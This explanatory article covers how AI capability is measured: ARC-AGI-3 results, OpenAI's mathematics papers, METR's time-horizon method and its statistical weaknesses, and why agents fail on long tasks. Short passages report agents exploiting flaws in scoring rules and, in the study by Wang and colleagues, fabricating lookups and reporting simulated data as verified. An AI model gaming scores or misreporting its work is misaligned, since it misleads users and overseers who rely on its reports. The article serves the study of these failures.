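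ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1 per cent at launch (ARC Prize Foundation, "ARC-AGI-3", March 2026).

Later scores depend heavily on what a model retains between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for such a setup after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the standard one. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires a shared setup without any company's special settings. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

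ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, switching to the adapted setup raised the score from 17.5 to 98 per cent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one. The best score on the standard setup that month was probably Claude Fable 5.2's 79 per cent, which Mowshowitz reports in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026).

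A model has the same parameters in both setups, so the gap between its two scores reflects how well it can use its earlier work, not what it learned in training. The standard score is better for comparing companies, while the adapted score is a better guide to whether a current system can master an unfamiliar game. The adapted results show that one can. GPT-6 Astra did not win by trying everything, since it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels in the adapted setup.

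It kept notes, in its own compact code, on the positions of objects, the effects of each control and plans several moves long. The models in Apple's experiments had done badly at keeping track of an exact procedure.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain these scores, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for them. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because some of its other games are public and a developer could build many more. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the scores do not show which stage produced the ability.

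### OpenAI's mathematics release

Unsolved mathematics problems leave even less room for recall, because no solution has been published. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results by an internal version of Astra. One gives the maximum volume, in any number of dimensions, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

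Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. That figure excludes failures, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a comment by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company had tried other major problems without success. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

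On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", October 2026). Mowshowitz, in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), writes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable code (Xena Project, "...and the proof is checked in Lean", November 2026).

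The pretrained model behind these results might have found some of the proofs in a few million attempts, but nobody outside OpenAI can test that. Whichever stage of training produced the gains, the prediction that they would soon run out has held up poorly. In early 2025, researchers were arguing about whether training helped models with school competition problems, and by late 2026 models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

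### What checkable problems leave open

A success rate of 9 per cent is very useful when a computer can check the proofs. A developer can run the model on thousands of problems, use the checker to discard the failures, and keep the rest. The same rate would be nearly useless for business plans or legal advice, because an expert would have to study every answer to find the good ones and might not recognise them. Mathematics and ARC-AGI also resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

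These results also don't show how well a model can decide what to work on. OpenAI's model received problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely and thought worth solving. The results also vary in importance. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI uses mathematicians' opinions to sort the unsolved problems in its collection by significance. ARC Prize describes a similar limit in its games, which have fixed rules and definite endings, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

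## How the length of tasks AI can finish is measured

Benchmark scores show how models compare, but not how much work each could do. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express capability in hours of human work. A model with a one-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scoring rule. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 of them. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Another is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it, which takes 56 minutes. The longest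 tasks take many hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They had no usable human time for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

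METR gives each model tools and runs it as an agent on every task, usually six to eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious attempts in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Success usually falls as tasks get longer, since a long task offers more chances to go wrong. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time explained about 80 per cent of the variation in average success between tasks. METR therefore treats human time as a measure of difficulty and fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

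p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are the values that make the curve match the model's results most closely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

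METR gives less weight to tasks that are close variants of each other. In a group of 16 variants, each task counts a quarter as much as a task with no variants, so the group counts as four tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent tries three tasks eight times each.

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 63% | 62% |
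| 4 hours | 2 | 25% | 25% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 57 minutes and β = 0.52. For the 30-minute task, log₂ 57 − log₂ 30 is about 0.93. Multiplying by 0.52 gives 0.48, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.48)) is 0.62.

The same curve gives the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed four times in five. The odds of success are then four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.52, gives 2.7. The 50 per cent horizon of 57 minutes must therefore be halved 2.7 times, which makes the 80 per cent horizon about nine minutes.

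A real fit uses many more tasks, but these three show a weakness of the method. The agent never attempted a 57-minute task, and its horizon is an estimate from a curve drawn between the 30-minute and four-hour tasks. If it had also succeeded on most of the four-hour attempts, the curve would have reached 50 per cent only beyond the range of the data.

### What an hour of time horizon means

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the hours in a time horizon refer to a human expert's working time. Many people misread them as how long an AI system can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. An agent could also run for three days on something a person could do in an afternoon.

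Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault and makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

A model's chance of success can vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50 per cent horizon does not mean it has an even chance on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again may help a user whose job resembles one of the tasks with mixed results, but it would probably waste money on a job like those GPT-5 always failed.

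The hours also depend on which human does the work. METR's experts know the field but have never seen the task, much like a newly hired freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio held everywhere, a 12-hour horizon would cover work that an experienced maintainer could do in roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

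METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some fields, the time a task takes humans predicts a model's success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

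### The published horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

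In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89.

The models had not improved between the two measurements, but older ones did worse on the new collection of tasks and newer ones did better, which made the trend line steeper. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So even the choice of software tasks can change the doubling time by about a fifth.

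The table shows horizons from the larger collection.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
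| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction that METR made in March 2026. A software setting had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which moved the point where the curve reaches 50 per cent and inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20 per cent. The other figures in the table date from January, so those for the newest of these models are probably a little too high.

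On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Any result in that range is better read as "about 16 hours or more" than as a precise length.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined skills that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working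 week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures fit the earlier series reasonably well. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between METR's two estimates from January, 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. But the two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

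### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best models well. None of the 228 would take a person more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build much longer ones.

The shortage of hard tasks is clearest for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and few were left. This is why the interval around the estimate extends much further up, to 66 hours, than down, to 5.3 hours.

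METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve again to each new sample, and the spread of the results gives the interval. If a sample leaves out the few long tasks that the model failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply. The width of Opus 4.6's interval therefore reflects METR's shortage of suitable tasks more than inconsistency in the model's performance.

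The human times for long tasks are also the least reliable. Paying several experts to spend days on the same task is expensive, and some of them give up. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours in the January collection, and it relied on estimates for the rest.

### How much the modelling choices matter

In a note of March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under different assumptions.

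| Change to the calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Use private tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

Giving Opus 4.6 a perfect score on short tasks lowers its horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its results have improved. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the fitting procedure penalises any failure on them heavily. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed one. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, predicting more failures on easy tasks but also falling to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter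 task length.

The flat curve also lowers the model's 80 per cent horizon to about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. Other reasonable curves would raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent and lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent. In METR's own cross-validation, which tests a fitted curve on tasks left out of the fitting, a version that uses the same β for every model did better.

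The result for private tasks depends on very few of them. METR has published a small share of its tasks, including five eight-hour research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that the newer model had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or a model more accurate. METR concluded that the difference probably just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

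Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, so random errors tend to exaggerate the horizons of the best models.

To estimate how much errors in the human times had inflated the horizon, METR added further random errors, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to a horizon with no errors. For Opus 4.6, this gave the 7.6 hours in the table, 36 per cent less than the uncorrected figure. METR warns against relying on the exact number, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

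Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and some of the people who failed would presumably have needed much longer to succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The two corrections would partly cancel out, but nobody has published a combined estimate.

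Nearly all of these alternatives fall within the interval METR had already published for Opus 4.6, so that interval reflected the uncertainty fairly. Quoting "12 hours" without it is a mistake, and so is ranking two models whose intervals mostly overlap.

### Ten times longer is not always equally harder

METR's formula treats each doubling of the time a human needs to finish a task as the same increase in difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

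The two Berkeley statisticians replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. All the systems shared the same curve. A more elaborate version also gave each task its own difficulty, so one one-hour task could be harder than another. Both versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard approach.

For most task lengths, the curve was close to the straight line that METR assumes, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. This means a typical 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a typical two-minute one. A system that can do half of the two-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do half of the 30-minute tasks, which increases its horizon many times over. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement than going from 3 to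 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of an hour is above the top. Part of the rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 therefore came from crossing a range where extra length added little difficulty. This does not explain the growth in 2025 and 2026, when the leading models' horizons were already above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

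Equal increases in time horizon don't necessarily represent equal increases in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal intervals, and that claims about whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need them. The objection applies to both claims. If horizons double every four months, it doesn't follow that capability doubles too, and if the doubling time grew to eight months, that might mean only that longer tasks had become disproportionately hard. Hours of human work are still easier to interpret than points on an index, as long as nobody treats them as a unit of intelligence.

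The shape of the curve seems to matter less for comparing models than for measuring any one of them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, and also tried a formula in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two formulas ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude. The paper recommends treating such horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark rather than as fixed properties of a model.

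### Why the doubling time is more reliable

Most of the errors described so far affect the length of a horizon much more than its rate of growth. If METR's experts were all slow, and every task really took half as long as METR thinks, an earlier model's one-hour horizon would become 30 minutes and a later model's 12-hour horizon would become six hours. The later horizon would still be 12 times as long, so the doubling time would not change.

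An error that affects only the newest models changes the doubling time, but not by much. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon grew from about 60 minutes to 719, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. METR's adjustment for errors in human completion times barely affects models before Opus 4.5 but cuts Opus 4.6 to 458 minutes. That leaves 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. The lowest estimate in METR's note, 309 minutes, combines private tasks, the adjustment for errors and a slightly different curve. Even that implies a doubling about every five months, faster than the original seven-month trend.

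ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as individual experts typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The analysis did not account for the possibility that METR assigned its strongest experts to its hardest tasks. If so, a typical expert would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, while the recorded times for easy tasks would be about right. The measured horizons of the best models would then be too short compared with those of older models, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

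The best-supported finding is that agents' time horizons on well-specified, automatically scored software tasks have doubled every three to five months in recent years. The November figures show no sign of a stall on such tasks. It is much less certain that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours rather than six or 20. It is also much less certain that the pace increased between 2023 and 2026, because the estimated doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year. Kwa and colleagues were likewise more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

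### Tasks that take weeks

Longer tasks may not solve the measurement problem. Cotra doubts that the time horizon stays meaningful once it reaches several weeks of work. A person fixing one failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, and couldn't usefully split the work line by line among colleagues. A month-long project is easier to divide. One programmer can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its stock control, and a written plan may help both.

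If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months.

Precise specifications also matter more at this scale. By March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Either would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra judged that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified tasks, when METR's standard tasks gave an estimate of 12 hours. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that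 a project wouldn't count as long just because one person had to do its parts one after another.

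## Why agents fail on long tasks

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the simplest explanation is that each step adds another chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in slides for a Harvard talk to argue that language models are "doomed". In his version, each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 per cent, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

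Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens and still reach the right answer, so either their error rate is very low or their errors are not all fatal. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra of the error-compounding argument but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

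An agent's chance of staying on track in a long task depends heavily on whether it can recover from errors. Suppose an agent goes off track on 1 per cent of steps, and each further step has a 20 per cent chance of putting it back on track. Its chance of being on track levels off at about 95 per cent. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004 per cent. Miranda leaves open which description fits real systems better, particularly those that use a program to check their work.

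### Small gains in reliability

Even if all three assumptions held, long tasks would not be out of reach. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps, H, that a model completes with overall success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
|---|---|---|
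| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than a point to its score on short questions, but lets it finish tasks ten times as long. Scores on short benchmarks can therefore level off while the length of the tasks models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

### Keeping a running sum

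Sinha and colleagues then tested how long models can follow a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model in the first group tested, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

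The models also made more mistakes per turn as they went on. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to control the share of wrong totals. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, so its length alone was not the problem. Their accuracy fell as the team added errors. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

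The reasoning models the team tested did not show this effect. They were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models without written reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

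In a final test, the team gave reasoning models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply a success rate of 99.99 per cent per step and Gemini's about 99.81 per cent. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then account for an 18-fold difference in length.

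Adding up numbers is far simpler than repairing software, and an ordinary program would do it without error. The experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task because it carries out a plan badly, even when it understands the plan. In real projects, an agent also has to choose the plan and detect when that plan stops working.

### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50 per cent time horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

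chance of success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

An agent that can do an eight-hour task might fail a 16-hour one simply because it has more chances to fail. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing each eight-hour day's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts horizons at higher success rates. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

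When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came fairly close to this prediction, but later models did not. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figures for Opus 4.5 from METR's older task set. The table also includes METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 and the corrected ones from March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated |
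|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.6 hours | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |

### Why the prediction failed

Failures on very short tasks explain part of the gap. At a constant rate of failure per minute, an agent with a 12-hour half-life should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts, but the best models fail easy tasks more often. When METR (2026) counted Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50 per cent horizon fell to nine hours. With a nine-hour half-life, Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 2.9 hours, which is much closer to the measured one.

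Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can also lower the ratio of an agent's 80 per cent horizon to its 50 per cent horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50 per cent horizon is about 3.9 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is only 43 minutes. The ratio is 0.18 instead of 0.32, even though each task follows Ord's model exactly.

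METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its chance of success varies widely between tasks, even among those near its horizon. If it had an even chance on each of these tasks, six attempts would all succeed on about one task in 64 and all fail on about one in 64. Nearly every task would have both successes and failures, but METR found this mix on only about a third. GPT-5's success depended mostly on which task it received, and much less on bad luck during an attempt.

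Researchers disagree about how much this lowers the 80 per cent horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that gave each task its own difficulty, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but under a minute for tasks chosen at random, because some of those are unusually hard. A statistician who works with METR replied that, for the best recent systems, a similar statistical model had produced 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's own estimates. The reanalysis had treated rough estimates of human working times as measurements, which probably exaggerated the differences in difficulty.

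The risk of failure may also fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It adds a number, κ, to Ord's model:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If κ is below 1, an agent's risk of failing is highest at the start and falls as it works. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.15 times the 50 per cent horizon, or about 1.8 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with METR's estimate of 1.2 hours. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would then complete 35 per cent of 24-hour tasks, compared with 25 per cent under the half-life model, but only 84 per cent of 72-minute tasks, compared with 93 per cent.

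Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that the hazard rate is probably not constant. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a κ below 1, because hard tasks cause most of the early failures and the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks. Success rates alone cannot show whether agents really become less likely to fail as they work.

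People had a κ of about 0.37, so their success rates fell more slowly on very long tasks. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would have left them below 1 per cent. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, although pooling people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

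Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well in the middle range but differ at high reliability. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99 per cent horizon a twentieth as long as METR's does. A company that needs 99 successes in 100 can learn little from a 50 per cent horizon.

### Where errors enter

Records of failed runs show more directly how agents go wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failures by six multi-agent systems working mostly on research questions. They had Anthropic's Claude read each full record and trace the failure to the earliest error that led to it.

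In the 88 runs from the main collection, the median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through. Across all 95 runs, about 42 per cent of the original errors were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26 per cent were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up. In 74 runs, the agents kept the mistaken information and used it again. Their later steps therefore depended on their earlier ones, and memory, which a long task requires, helped spread the error.

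In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in most of these runs no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents changed their plan, they usually changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same problem returned. None of their responses fully removed the error.

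That last result is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the study left out runs in which an agent corrected its mistake and finished the task. The systems were also older than the best agents of late 2026, and no second human reader checked Claude's classifications. But Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of the runs that already had one.

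Checking helps most when the checker has information that the worker lacked or ignored. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and tests let it catch and fix nine in ten of them, the remaining error rate is 0.1 per cent, and the length of task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistakes as the first and so catch far fewer of them. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 per cent of the runs, though they did not rerun the tasks to test this.

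Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the error was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

### The software around the model

Some failures had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues searched 58 records from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, which crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these failures mostly blamed one of the specialists.

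The software that runs a model as an agent controls what the model remembers, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. The choice of setup made a very large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but the effect is usually smaller. When METR moved its original tasks to different testing software, GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only the change for GPT-4o was statistically distinguishable from chance. An agent's error rate per step therefore depends on both the model and its software, so developers can lower it without training a new model.

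### Whether cost rises faster than length

For a given model, the cost of a run can rise much faster than the length of the task, because an agent normally rereads its history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. Developers reduce this cost by storing earlier computation and summarising old steps.

Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent needs two attempts on average to complete a task at its 50 per cent horizon and four to complete one twice as long. Each attempt at the longer task also costs at least twice as much, so the cost per success is at least four times as high.

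In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart of performance against spending to estimate how agents' hourly cost changes with task length. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the horizon's length in human hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long required about 25 times the budget. At its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Ord concluded that the hourly cost was probably also rising from one generation of models to the next, and that METR's trend partly reflected unsustainable spending.

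His figures probably overstate what agents spend on a typical task. The chart shows the maximum budget allowed for each task, and a model's horizon at a given budget depends partly on whether that budget covers the longest and most expensive tasks. Costs calculated from token counts in METR's data are much lower. At ordinary prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Across successive models, successful runs near the 50 per cent horizon cost around 3 per cent of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. These figures make agents look cheaper than they are, because they leave out failed runs and the models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them.

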